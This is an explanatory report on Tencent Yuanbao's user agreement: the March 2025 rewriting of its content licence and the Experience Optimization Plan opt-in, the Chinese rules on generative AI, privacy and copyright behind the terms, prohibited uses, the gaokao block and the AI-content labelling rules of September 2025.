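# Tencent Yuanbao's User Agreement and Content Rules

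## Yuanbao and the law behind its terms, 2023 to February 2025

Tencent Yuanbao (腾讯元宝) is a general-purpose AI assistant from Tencent, the Chinese company that runs the messaging services WeChat and QQ. People type or speak a question, or upload a picture or a file, and a large language model writes the reply. Anyone who registers accepts a user agreement, which covers what Tencent may do with that material and what the user may not do with the assistant. Tencent must have such an agreement under China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, more than nine months before Yuanbao's launch.

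### The assistant and its models

Tencent released Yuanbao on 30 May 2024, building it on its own Hunyuan models, which it already used heavily in-house. According to a 2024 broker's note carried by Futu, the models' daily usage inside Tencent was 200 million, across more than 600 businesses and scenarios, and Yuanbao's answers owed their depth to the articles on WeChat's public accounts.

In February 2025 Tencent added DeepSeek-R1, another company's model, to Yuanbao. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, had published R1 the month before, and its own app was then the best-known chatbot in China. The app-store description reproduced by Mergeek lists both Tencent's T1 and DeepSeek-R1, and advertises answers to photographed homework questions, voice calls and advice on university applications. A Yuanbao user may therefore be reading output from either company's model under the same brand and contract.

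Yuanbao's daily users rose twentyfold between February and March 2025, according to Tencent's financial reports as cited in AI Product Hub's *Tencent Yuanbao Review*. *Tencent Grants Users More Rights in Latest Chatbot T&Cs* (Lv, 2025) reported that by 6 March Yuanbao had replaced DeepSeek's app as the most downloaded free app on Apple's mainland China store. Many of the new users read the terms, and a dispute over Tencent's licence to their content broke out within days.

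Yuanbao did not keep that position. Ma (2026), in *Yuanbao Party Falls Short of Meeting Tencent's Great AI Expectations*, cites figures from the research firm QuestMobile showing that Yuanbao had 20.84 million weekly users at the end of 2025, compared with 155 million for ByteDance's Doubao and 81.56 million for DeepSeek. Tencent then gave away a billion yuan in cash over the 2026 Spring Festival. Monthly users reached 114 million but had fallen to 37.33 million by September, according to *腾讯AI内部赛马，元宝为何输？* (2026), a column by 竞合人工智能 on why Yuanbao lost ground inside Tencent. That month Doubao had 419 million, Alibaba's Qwen 158 million and DeepSeek 123 million. The column does not name the monitoring firm behind the September figures and notes that firms count differently, but Doubao's lead of eleven to one is too large for counting methods to explain.

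字母榜's *元宝将杀入个人智能体大战* (2026) reported that attention inside Tencent had moved to WorkBuddy, an AI agent for office work. Tang Daosheng, who heads Tencent's cloud division, still argued in August 2026 that Yuanbao could catch up if its answers were accurate, current and drawn from authoritative sources, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯汤道生：元宝仍然有很大的赶超机会* (2026). Yuanbao's user base has shrunk, but the agreement still binds tens of millions of people.

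### The documents and the parties

Two documents apply to every user: the user agreement (腾讯元宝用户服务协议) and a set of privacy guidelines on which personal information Yuanbao collects and why. WeChat refers its own users to both in a notice on its AI features, where it calls the guidelines a privacy policy. 新闻聚焦速览's *AI功能使用须知* (2026) reposted the notice in July 2026.

That notice belongs to a further layer, the rules for a single feature. In it, WeChat tells users that it supplies only the entry point and that Yuanbao supplies the service. A similar notice for WeChat's screenshot tool, reposted in 每日头条纪事's *"问AI"功能使用须知* (2026), refers users to Yuanbao's service agreement and personal-information rules. A person can therefore come under Yuanbao's terms by tapping a menu item in WeChat, without installing Yuanbao.

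The best-documented versions of the agreement are from early 2025. *腾讯控股（700.HK）*, a weekly note from the brokerage First Shanghai (李 and 吕, 2025), dates the disputed text to 27 February 2025 and reports three revisions between 1 and 5 March. Lv describes the version dated 4 March. For the agreement's clauses, this section and the account of the licence rely on such press and broker reports, not on Tencent's own text. WeChat's notice of July 2026 names the agreement but gives no date for it, so it does not show whether the March 2025 wording still applies.

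The Tencent company that contracts with Yuanbao users is probably Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems Company Limited (深圳市腾讯计算机系统有限公司), the group's main operating company for consumer services. AI Product Hub, a software directory, lists it as Yuanbao's developer, and Tencent's general privacy policy, copied in TermsHub's *版本对比* (2026), lists it as the service provider. This is an inference, because neither source is the Yuanbao contract and a developer need not be the contracting party. The company's identity matters to a user with a claim because "Tencent" is a group of companies, and a Chinese court will want the right legal person as defendant.

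The reports do not set out the clause under which Tencent may change the terms. They do show the practice: three rewrites in five days, all of them in the users' favour. Changes in the other direction would meet some limits in general law, whatever the clause provides:

- Under Article 543 of the Civil Code, the parties may change a contract by agreement. A company that wants to change its terms alone has to find that agreement somewhere, typically in a clause that treats continued use as consent.
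- Article 496 covers standard terms, meaning terms that one side drafts in advance and does not negotiate. The drafter must take reasonable steps to point out any term that touches the other side's major interests. If it fails to, and the other side misses or misunderstands the term, that side may argue that the term never became part of the contract.
- Under Article 14 of the Personal Information Protection Law, a company that relies on consent must ask again when it changes the purpose of processing, the method, or the kinds of information it processes.

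The last of these is the hardest for Tencent to avoid through the wording of its terms. If chats contain personal information, as they usually do, Tencent needs new consent to use them for a new purpose.

### What the Interim Measures require

Seven central bodies jointly issued the Interim Measures in July 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, led the group, which included the ministries responsible for industry, science, education and public security. The Measures are a departmental rule, which ranks below statutes passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee and below the State Council's administrative regulations. The penalties reflect this rank, as Article 21 mostly refers regulators to the fines in existing statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those contain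 nothing suitable, regulators may warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the fault. They may suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

Article 2 applies the Measures to services that use generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies and research institutes that build or use such models without offering them to that public. The Measures therefore applied to Yuanbao from its launch, but largely not to Tencent's internal use of Hunyuan.

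Article 9 of the Measures is the origin of the user agreement. It requires a provider to sign a service agreement with users who register, setting out the rights and obligations of both sides. It prescribes no licence terms and does not settle who owns a reply. Other articles limit the terms slightly. Under Article 7, for instance, a provider that trains on personal information needs the person's consent or another legal basis. But the Measures did not require the broad licence of February 2025, which Tencent wrote itself.

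The same article makes the provider responsible as a "producer of online information content". The term comes from the CAC's earlier rules on online content, where it means whoever makes, copies or publishes the material. On a social network, the producer is normally the person who posts, while the company running the site is treated separately, as a platform, and has lighter duties. Because the Measures treat a chatbot's provider as the producer, Tencent cannot tell the CAC that it only hosted someone else's words if Yuanbao generates something unlawful. A disclaimer in the user agreement would not change this, because the CAC is not a party to it.

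This responsibility is a duty to the state. It does not make Tencent the owner of what the model writes, or by itself entitle a user to compensation for a wrong answer. Users remain answerable for what they publish and have their own duties on banned content and labelling.

Article 17 adds two procedures, a security assessment and an algorithm filing, for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The CAC interprets this phrase broadly enough to include public chatbots. TC260-003, a technical standard from February 2024, gives an idea of what the security assessment involves. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. For the algorithm filing, the provider gives the CAC its name, the form of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment.

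The CAC developed a filing specifically for generative AI services out of these, and began publishing the results in April 2024. An app already online must display the name and filing number of the model it uses. By the end of 2024 the CAC had recorded filings for 302 services, and local offices had registered a further 105 apps and functions that year that call a model filed by somebody else. Yuanbao could in principle be listed through a filing for Hunyuan or through a registration for a model that Tencent did not make. The published entry for the filing number shown in the app would be better evidence of the responsible company than a software directory, because it names the company that has answered to the regulator for that model.

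### When DeepSeek's model writes the reply

The Measures contain no special rule for a company that runs another company's model, but the definition in Article 22 largely settles who is responsible. A provider is any organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide a generative AI service, including through a programming interface (API), which lets one company's software call another's model. A company that offers such a service is therefore a provider whether or not it trained the model. Tencent offers Yuanbao to the public, so it has the duties of Article 9 towards the user and the CAC, whichever model the user has selected.

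DeepSeek's legal position depends on how Tencent accesses R1. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run the model commercially and disclaims all warranties. If Tencent runs a copy on its own servers, DeepSeek provides no service, and Tencent can claim little back under the licence if the model causes losses. If Tencent instead calls DeepSeek's API, DeepSeek is also a provider. The CAC could then pursue both companies, which would divide the cost under their own contract. The user's agreement would still be with Tencent.

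The Guangzhou Internet Court reached a similar result in February 2024, a year before DeepSeek came to Yuanbao. The defendant ran a website whose image generator relied on another firm's model. The generator had produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and the holder of the Chinese rights sued. The court treated the operator as a provider under the Interim Measures, ordered it to prevent further infringing pictures and awarded 10,000 yuan. It refused to order the deletion of training material, because the operator had not trained the model. The court also faulted the operator for not warning users, in a service agreement or elsewhere, against infringing other people's copyright. The judgment does not bind other Chinese courts, and it concerned copyright, not bad advice or defamation. Still, it gives a company in Tencent's position a practical reason to put warnings in its user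 agreement, beyond the duty to have an agreement.

Whether DeepSeek receives what users type also depends on where the model runs. If Tencent runs a copy on its own servers, user input does not have to leave Tencent. The app-store text advertises a "high-speed dedicated line" for DeepSeek-R1, but that phrase does not establish whose machines run the model.

If data did go to DeepSeek, Article 11 of the Measures would forbid Tencent from unlawfully passing on inputs and usage records, and the Personal Information Protection Law would determine what counts as lawful. Under Article 21 of that law, Tencent could engage DeepSeek as a contractor that processes data only on instructions, and would have to supervise it. If DeepSeek could use the data for its own purposes, such as training, Article 23 would require Tencent to tell users the recipient's name, contact details and purpose, and the kinds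 of data it receives, and to obtain their separate consent. General acceptance of the user agreement would not be enough. Users can therefore check whether the privacy guidelines list DeepSeek as a recipient.

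## The content licence and its rewriting in March 2025

Tencent's agreement of 27 February 2025 gave the company almost every right over users' material except ownership. Users objected, and by 5 March Tencent had narrowed the content licence and promised not to use a user's content to improve its models unless that user turned on a setting.

### What the February licence allowed

According to Lv, the original text gave Tencent and its affiliates an "irrevocable, transferable, sublicensable, non-exclusive, unrestricted, permanent and free" licence over both inputs and outputs. In a copyright licence these words normally have the following meanings:

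- Irrevocable: the user cannot take the permission back, even by closing the account.
- Transferable: Tencent can hand the licence to another company, which then takes Tencent's place.
- Sublicensable: Tencent can keep its licence and also let other companies use the content, for a fee if it likes.
- Non-exclusive: the user can go on using the content and can license it to others.
- Unrestricted: the licence has no limit of purpose or territory.
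- Permanent: the licence has no end date. In practice it lasts as long as the copyright, which for an individual author in China runs until 50 years after death.
- Free: Tencent owes the user nothing, whatever it earns from the content.

None of this made Tencent the owner of the content. A licence is permission to do things that would otherwise infringe copyright. The owner can also sell the work, refuse permission to others and sue people who copy it. Article 27 of China's Copyright Law requires a written contract to transfer the economic rights, and Article 29 bars the other party from exercising any right that the owner has not expressly licensed or transferred.

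A licence this wide can still take away much of the value of owning the copyright. Suppose a novelist uploads an unpublished chapter and asks Yuanbao to tighten the dialogue. Under the February text, she keeps the copyright and can offer the chapter to a publisher. But publishers usually want exclusive rights, which she can't truthfully promise because Tencent already holds a licence that she cannot cancel. Because the reported wording also mentions affiliates, Tencent could pass the chapter, without paying her, to China Literature, a company it controls that runs some of the country's largest online-fiction sites.

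There is no report that Tencent did this or planned to. The novelist could also have challenged it in court, because Article 10 of the Copyright Law makes the decision to publish a work a personal right of the author, separate from the economic rights. A judge might well refuse to treat a chatbot's standard terms as consent to first publication.

The same licence covered the edited chapter that Yuanbao sent back. Ownership of such output is unsettled in China, as Zhao Zhanling, a partner at Beijing Javy Law Firm, told Lv. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man was the author of a picture he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, because his prompts and settings reflected his own choices. Output shaped less by the user may have no copyright. The novelist is in a better position than most users because the edited chapter still contains her sentences, and she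 keeps her copyright in them.

Tencent needs some permission to use what users submit. Yuanbao cannot edit a chapter without copying it to a server, and Tencent has to store the conversation so the user can return to it. Social networks often ask for sublicensable rights as well, because their users post material for others to see and share. Conversations with an assistant are normally private, and Tencent can answer users without a right to resell what they write.

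### The protest and Tencent's apology

Users noticed the clause at the end of February, within days of its date. On Weibo, China's main microblogging site, a blogger who writes novels questioned whether the agreement was fair and called on other authors of original work to stop using Yuanbao. According to Lv, lawyers criticised Tencent for giving itself too much freedom without defining the limits of that freedom.

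Such critics could have challenged the clause under Article 497 of the Civil Code, which invalidates a standard term that excludes the other party's main rights or unreasonably restricts them. Tencent rewrote the clause before anyone could get a ruling on whether the article applied.

Tencent's public relations director, Zhang Jun, apologised publicly and stressed that the rights in inputs and outputs had not changed hands, according to 李 and 吕. This was accurate but addressed only part of the complaint. Much of the online argument was about who owned the content, which the February text had not changed. However, that text had allowed Tencent to use, pass on and sell the content largely regardless of who owned it.

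### Three revisions in five days

李 and 吕 count three revisions but do not date each one. Lv reports two of them, on 1 and 4 March. The two accounts are consistent. In both, the changes start on 1 March, and the opt-in setting that 李 and 吕 place in the second revision is the main feature of the text that Lv dates to 4 March. The third revision would then have followed on 4 or 5 March, too late or too small to be included in Lv's article of 6 March. That date is an inference, and 李 and 吕 are the only source for the third revision's contents.

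In the first revision Tencent deleted "permanent" and "irrevocable" and limited its use of content to purposes such as model optimisation. Under that wording it could no longer publish or sell the novelist's chapter. It could still train a model on the chapter without asking her, which worries many writers more because language models can learn to imitate an author's style and sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word. It is unclear from either account whether Tencent also deleted "transferable" and "sublicensable". If those terms stayed, a company receiving the licence from Tencent could have used the content only for the purposes allowed to Tencent.

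The second revision reversed the default. Tencent agreed not to use inputs or outputs to optimise models unless the user activated the Experience Optimization Plan (体验优化计划).

In the third, Tencent added a statement to the agreement that copyright in inputs and outputs was not transferred, along with a data-management function. The statement added little to the novelist's rights, though it would make it harder for Tencent to claim her copyright in a dispute. The function could matter more if it lets her delete the chapter, but 李 and 吕 do not say what it does.

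Zhao judged that the changes had significantly reduced Tencent's rights. He said the new terms limited use to providing, maintaining and improving services, which he called much more reasonable. Those purposes are wider than model optimisation, which is all the reported promise covers. With the plan off, Tencent presumably still stores chats and may examine them to trace a fault, or to redesign a feature, which improves the service without any training. The setting therefore does not guarantee that nobody at Tencent will analyse a chat.

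A chapter uploaded on 28 February is a harder case, because the licence the novelist granted then was supposedly permanent and irrevocable. Neither account says that Tencent expressly gave up the rights it acquired under the first text. She could argue that the new agreement replaced the old one for all her content. Article 498 of the Civil Code would support her, because it requires a court to choose the meaning less favourable to the drafter when a standard term has more than one reasonable meaning.

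### Turning the plan on, and off again

The Experience Optimization Plan is off by default. According to Lv's account of the 4 March text, a user who turns it on grants Tencent a free, non-exclusive, worldwide licence. The word "worldwide" does not broaden the licence's territory, because the unrestricted February licence already had no territorial limit. Lv's description does not include "transferable", "sublicensable" or the other words that had caused most of the alarm. If the agreement also omits them, Article 29 of the Copyright Law favours the user, because Tencent cannot exercise a right that she has not expressly granted.

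Neither Lv nor 李 and 吕 report any rule on what happens to earlier content when a user turns the plan off. Suppose the novelist turns it on in April, uploads her chapter and turns it off in June. Tencent needs her permission for each new use, so chapters she uploads after June should stay out of training. What happens to the April chapter depends on what it contains and how far Tencent has got in using it for training.

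Copyright law gives her a reasonable case for stopping further use. The licence apparently has no fixed term, and Article 563 of the Civil Code allows either party to end an open-ended contract for continuing performance on reasonable notice. Turning off the setting looks like such notice, although Tencent could reply that she licensed the April chapter permanently when she uploaded it.

If the text contains personal information, as a diary would but most novels would not, the Personal Information Protection Law adds stricter rules. Article 15 lets a person withdraw consent at any time, whatever the contract says, but withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. Article 47 then requires the company to delete the information or, if deletion is technically difficult, to stop all processing except storage and necessary security measures.

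Tencent can remove a chapter from a dataset before training, but it can't easily remove the chapter's effect from a finished model, because training spreads the effect of each text across billions of numerical weights. The reliable remedy is to train the model again without the chapter. It is also unsettled whether those weights count as personal information under Chinese law. An author with an unpublished manuscript who turns the plan on may therefore be unable to reverse that decision fully.

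### Yuanbao's opt-in and the legal minimum

The content licence sets out what Tencent may do with material as a work. The privacy guidelines treat the same material as information about people, and cover what Tencent collects, how long it keeps it, who receives it and how a user can have it deleted. The law determines much of what the guidelines must provide. Press coverage in March 2025 concentrated on the licence and did not quote the guidelines.

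Article 11 of the Interim Measures bars providers from collecting unnecessary personal information. Article 17 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires Tencent to tell users clearly why and how it processes their information, what kinds it processes and how long it keeps them. No rule sets a specific number of days for keeping chats, but Article 19 of the same law allows storage only for the shortest time the purpose requires. The Interim Measures also prohibit unlawfully keeping inputs and usage records that could identify the user, and require providers to respond promptly to requests to see, copy, correct or delete personal information. Separate conditions apply to sharing, and would apply if Tencent sent chats to DeepSeek.

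Training has the strictest requirements. Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires companies to use lawfully sourced data, respect other people's intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Article 14 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires consent to be informed, voluntary and explicit, and such consent is hard to find in a broad licence that most people accept without reading. Article 16 bars a company from refusing service to someone who withholds consent, unless it needs the information to provide the service. Yuanbao can answer a question without training on it, so Tencent could not lawfully shut out users who leave the plan off.

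A user also cannot consent to training on behalf of the other people in a conversation, yet WeChat lets users send selected chat messages to Yuanbao, as the notice reposted by 新闻聚焦速览 shows.

TC260-003, the standard used in security assessments, gives more detailed guidance. A provider that trains on users' inputs must keep a record of their authorisation. It must also offer a convenient way to refuse, and tell users prominently that it is collecting inputs and how to stop it. If users refuse through a setting, they should be able to reach it from the main screen in no more than four clicks. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded this document on 1 November 2025 and keeps the right to refuse. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which is not binding in itself, but a company that ignored it would have trouble getting through the CAC's filing process.

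Both standards allow an opt-out system, in which the provider trains on inputs until the user objects. Yuanbao's opt-in rule is stricter because Tencent may not train on anything until the user agrees. It also covers outputs, whereas the standards' rule on refusal covers only inputs.

How far the opt-in goes beyond what the law requires depends on the material. The novelist's chapter contains little or no personal information, so Tencent needed only a valid copyright licence, which it could have tried to get through the general agreement. Asking separately was a real concession. For a chat about someone's health or family, Tencent needed proper consent anyway, or another legal basis, which would be hard to find for training. Health information is "sensitive" under Article 28 of the Personal Information Protection Law, and Article 29 requires separate consent for it. For such chats, the opt-in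 may do no more than the law requires, and a single switch for every kind of content may not even do that.

### DeepSeek, Kimi and Tongyi

During the dispute, critics compared Tencent's terms with those of other Chinese assistants. Lv reported the clauses of DeepSeek and of Kimi, an assistant from the start-up Moonshot AI. For Tongyi, Alibaba's assistant, this report uses the Tongyi user agreement (2025) itself, which Alibaba updated on 21 March 2025 and put into effect a week later.

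| Assistant | Date | Rights in inputs | Rights in outputs | Company's use of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | Revisions of 1–5 March 2025 | Unchanged by the agreement | Unchanged by the agreement | Model optimisation only if the user turns the plan on |
| DeepSeek | As reported on 6 March 2025 | User keeps them | User has them | Service optimisation, statistics, troubleshooting, security and similar purposes |
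| Kimi | As reported on 6 March 2025 | Original creator keeps the copyright | Not reported | Not reported |
| Tongyi | In force 28 March 2025 | User or original rights holder | User has any that exist, as far as the law allows | Providing, maintaining, developing and improving services, legal compliance, enforcing its terms and security |

DeepSeek's terms were far narrower than Tencent's February licence but compare less well with the March text. Lv mentions no setting that a DeepSeek user had to turn on before the company used chats for "service optimization", a phrase broad enough to include training. 李 and 吕 likewise found that Tencent's revised terms put more weight on active permission, while DeepSeek's left users with full rights. The reported Kimi clause covers only who owns an input. A user can own an input and still license it to Moonshot, so the clause does not establish whether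 Moonshot could train on it.

Tongyi's clause 10.3 lets Alibaba use content once it has encrypted and de-identified it so that nobody can trace it to a particular person. This protects a user's identity but does little for the novelist. Alibaba can still use her chapter without her name, and the clause gives her no way to keep it out of model development. If Alibaba cannot trace the material to anyone, it may not need consent under the Personal Information Protection Law either, which does not cover anonymised information.

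The Tongyi agreement also shows that owning an output may be of little use. Clause 2.2 limits the service to uses such as personal study, daily life and entertainment, and forbids commercial use of the output without the company's permission. The novelist would own Tongyi's edits, so far as anyone could, but would break the contract if she sold the edited chapter without permission. Under clause 10.2, she would also promise that everything she entered was her own work or that she had permission to use it.

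These clauses date from one month in 2025, and the companies may have changed them since. Alibaba relaunched the Tongyi app as Qwen that November, so the app probably has a new agreement. Any later change to Yuanbao's licence has drawn far less attention than the March 2025 changes did, so a user who wants the current terms can check the date on the agreement in the app and whether the plan is still off.

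## Prohibited uses, and the labelling rules of September 2025

The dispute of March 2025 concerned Tencent's rights over users' material under the user agreement. The agreement also restricts what users may do with Yuanbao, but press reports from that month do not list the prohibited uses. Chinese law determines much of what such a list must cover. Since 1 September 2025, the law has also required Tencent to explain in the agreement how Yuanbao labels AI-generated content.

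### Legal bans and business terms

Article 4 of the Interim Measures applies to both users and providers of generative AI. Its first paragraph forbids content that incites subversion of the state, endangers national security, damages the country's image or incites separatism. It also forbids content that promotes terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred, along with violent or obscene material and "false and harmful information". Some of these terms are vague, and Tencent is answerable to the CAC for whatever Yuanbao generates, so it has good reason to refuse borderline requests.

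Two other paragraphs protect third parties. One covers intellectual property and trade secrets, and the other covers people's health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and personal information. The rest of the article, on discrimination, transparency and accuracy, places duties mainly on providers.

Terms for AI assistants commonly ban five groups of uses, and Article 4 accounts for only some of them:

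| Prohibited use | Position under Article 4 | Whom the ban mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Generating content banned by law | Listed in the first paragraph | The state and the public |
| Infringing other people's rights | Listed | Rights holders and private individuals |
| Fraud and impersonation | Covered in part, as false information or misuse of a likeness | Victims |
| Attacking the service | Not listed, though criminal law covers hacking | Tencent and other users |
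| Training other models on outputs | Not listed | Tencent |

A company's terms can make these bans much more concrete than the law does, and can go beyond the list in the Measures. Alibaba's *使用政策* (2025), the usage policy for its Qwen assistant, does not bind Yuanbao users, but it gives examples of prompts to avoid, such as a request for a song in a named person's voice or a T-shirt design with a brand's logo. It also tells users not to rely on output about a person for decisions on credit, jobs, housing or medical care unless a human has reviewed it, a rule that Article 4 does not impose on users.

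The Criminal Law punishes people who break into or disrupt computer systems. A contract can also ban activity that involves no break-in, such as using automated scripts to send thousands of questions.

A ban on training is the clearest example of a business term. A rival could save much work by training its own model on Yuanbao's answers, a technique known as distillation. No article of the Interim Measures forbids this. DeepSeek expressly permits distillation from R1, so if Tencent's agreement bans it for every answer in Yuanbao, Tencent is stricter about R1's output than DeepSeek is. Without such a clause, Tencent would have to rely on unfair competition law, which is slower and less certain than a contract claim.

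### Enforcement against users

The difference between the two kinds of ban matters most when a user breaks one, because Article 14 of the Interim Measures has separate rules for illegal content and illegal conduct. When a provider finds illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the fault by retraining the model or by other means, and report to the authorities. When it finds a user engaged in illegal activity, it must warn the user, restrict functions, or suspend or end the service, and must also keep records and report the matter.

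If Tencent discovers that a user has asked Yuanbao for a forged police notice to use in a scam, it must act against the user and tell the authorities. A user who collects Yuanbao's answers to train a model may have broken only the contract. Tencent can close that user's account if its terms allow, but Article 14 does not require it to report someone only for breach of contract.

The article lists the measures and leaves the choice to "the law and the agreement", so Tencent does not have to start with a warning. This is why providers put sanctions in their terms. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, an earlier set of rules on AI-generated media in force since 10 January 2023, add account closure to the list. They also require providers to review users' inputs and the results, by software or by hand. Leaving the Experience Optimization Plan off therefore keeps a user's chats out of training, but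 they are still subject to moderation.

Article 14 sets no period for keeping its records. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months, and they may need to keep records of a suspected crime for longer.

Article 12 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires a convenient appeals channel, a published procedure and a stated time for replying, but lets the company choose the number of days. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law may also help a user whose account Tencent closes by software alone. It allows people to demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their interests, and to refuse such a decision if it was made only by automated means. Losing access to a free chatbot might not count as a major effect.

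Losing a WeChat account would probably matter more, since many people in China use WeChat for messages, payments and work. People who reach Yuanbao through WeChat's menus do face this risk. According to the notice reposted by 新闻聚焦速览, WeChat handles illegal use of the feature, infringement and complaints from other people under its own rules for personal accounts. The notice also makes users responsible for protecting other people's private information in the chats they send, so someone who misuses a friend's messages through Yuanbao could face a sanction in WeChat.

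### The university entrance exam

Tencent can also build restrictions into the product that apply to all users, whether or not they have broken a rule. In June 2026, for example, Yuanbao stopped answering photographed exam questions during the gaokao, the national university entrance exam.

Southern Metropolis Daily's *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？记者在考点实测！* (2026) tested the block at an exam site in Shenzhen with a screenshot of a mock paper. Doubao refused it at about 8.30 on the morning of 7 June. After the exam had started, the reporters sent the same screenshot to Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek, which replied that the function was temporarily closed or that they could not answer. The test used only one screenshot, but it shows that the block caught practice material as well as the live paper.

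The block was narrow. According to 定焦One's *大厂AI，激战高考* (2026), users could still have the assistants identify scenery and food in photographs, and typed conversations worked as usual. A candidate with a hidden phone could presumably have typed out a question, so the block could slow cheating, which matters in a timed exam, but not prevent it.

Tencent had done the same a year earlier. China Youth Daily's *“高考期间AI工具将禁用”？豆包、元宝等回应* (2026) cites a Tencent employee as saying that Yuanbao did not answer questions during the 2025 exam, and a user who reported that June seeing a message that the function was unavailable. Baidu, by contrast, said in late May 2026 that it had received no notice of restrictions on its assistant. 闪电新闻's commentary *科技向善，高考期间AI被“上锁”，技术首先要守护公平！* (2026) called the block a consensus among AI platforms. It therefore seems more likely that the companies coordinated, perhaps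 with official encouragement, than that they followed a published order. They had reason to be cautious, because supplying answers to a national exam can be a crime.

### From a general duty to a detailed standard

Chinese law already required AI labels before September 2025. Article 12 of the Interim Measures requires providers to label generated images, video and similar content in line with the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Those Provisions require all generated content to carry a mark that does not interfere with its use. They also require a prominent label where the content might confuse or mislead the public, and the services covered include chatbots, voice imitation and face generation. They did not specify the label's size or wording, or what a social network should do when it received a marked file.

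The Labelling Measures filled these gaps. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, dates their enactment to 7 March 2025. The CAC published them a week later. The covering notice, translated as China Internet Information Office's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), went to internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities in every province. The technical details are in GB 45438-2025, a national standard that took effect with the Measures on 1 September 2025. It is mandatory, unlike standards marked "GB/T".

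The two documents require explicit labels, which people can see or hear, in forms that vary by medium:

| Medium | Where the explicit label goes | What the standard adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text | At the start, at the end or within the text, or prominently beside it in the interface | Wording must convey both "AI" and "generated" or "synthesised" |
| Audio | At the start, at the end or within the recording, or in the interface | A spoken notice, or the rhythm of "AI" in Morse code |
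| Image | In a suitable place on the picture | At an edge or corner, with lettering at least 5% of the shortest side in height |
| Video | On the opening frames and around the player | The same minimum height, for at least two seconds |
| Virtual scene | On the opening view | Further labels during use are optional |

A label under each reply can therefore be enough for a Yuanbao chat. If Tencent lets users download, copy or export content, the file itself must contain the explicit label. It is less clear how this applies to text copied from the chat and pasted elsewhere, because no file is transferred.

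The implicit label goes into a file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the picture or recording. The standard prescribes a field called "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. It records whether the content is AI-generated, which company produced it and a reference number for the item. The field can also hold the same details about the platform that later distributes the content. The Measures also encourage digital watermarks, patterns hidden in the content itself, but do not require them.

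### Labelling terms in the user agreement

Article 8 of the Labelling Measures requires the user agreement to describe how the provider labels content and what the labels look like. The provider must also prompt users to read and understand the labelling rules. The Yuanbao agreement that Lv reported was dated 4 March 2025, ten days before the CAC published the Measures. Unless that text already described Yuanbao's labels, Tencent had to revise it again by September.

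A user may ask for a copy without the explicit label, for instance to print a poster without a visible mark. Under Article 9, Tencent may agree or refuse. Before it agrees, the user agreement must make clear that the user must label the content and is responsible for how they use it. Tencent must then keep logs for at least six months, including who received the copy. The exception covers only the explicit label, so the metadata must stay.

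Article 10 forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools or services for doing so. The word "maliciously" allows for accidents, such as a photo editor discarding metadata when it saves a file. The Deep Synthesis Provisions contain an older ban on using technical means to delete, alter or hide labels, which does not mention malice. A user who deliberately removes a label could therefore breach that ban even if they meant no harm.

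### One image from Yuanbao to WeChat

Suppose the novelist from the licence dispute asks Yuanbao for a picture of a lighthouse in a storm and posts it on her WeChat public account to advertise a book. The duties pass from one party to the next:

1. **Generation.** Tencent, as Yuanbao's provider, adds both labels. If the picture is 1,000 pixels on its shorter side, the visible lettering must be at least 50 pixels high. The metadata records that the picture is AI-generated, names the producer and gives the item a number.
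2. **Download.** Tencent must make sure that the saved file still has the visible label. If she wants a clean copy, she has to ask for one and accept the labelling duty herself.
3. **Posting.** She must declare that the picture is AI-generated and use the labelling function that WeChat provides. The label already on the picture does not release her from this.
4. **Checking.** WeChat, as the platform, must check the metadata. If it finds the AI label, it has to place a notice beside the post stating that the picture is AI-generated. It then adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata.
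5. **Reposting.** Another person who publishes the picture has the same duty to declare it, and the next platform has to check the file again.

If the file reaches WeChat without metadata but the novelist declares that the picture is AI-generated, WeChat must describe it in the notice as possibly AI-generated. If she also says nothing, but WeChat detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it must describe the picture as suspected AI content. These duties apply to publishing, so they probably don't cover a picture sent privately to one friend.

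The system should handle this case easily, because Tencent runs both services and can ensure that WeChat reads Yuanbao's metadata correctly. When a picture comes from a foreign generator that does not follow the Chinese standard, WeChat has only the user's declaration and its own detection software to rely on.

### Compliance and the labels' weaknesses

The CAC named Yuanbao in a notice of 2 September 2026 on the second phase of a four-month campaign against misuse of AI. According to 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026), regulators told Yuanbao, Doubao, Qwen and Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan to inspect themselves and improve their detection and blocking of content harmful to minors. The article lists Yuanbao and WeChat among the services that then improved their moderation and applied the labelling rules. It does not report a fine against Yuanbao or a finding that its labels had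 been missing.

Other companies have faced more direct action over labels. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the CAC found that three ByteDance products, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, had broken the labelling rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026), on the campaign's first phase, names Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu and DeepSeek in its title, but not Tencent. Tencent's absence is weak evidence that Yuanbao labels properly, since regulators do not examine every service equally closely.

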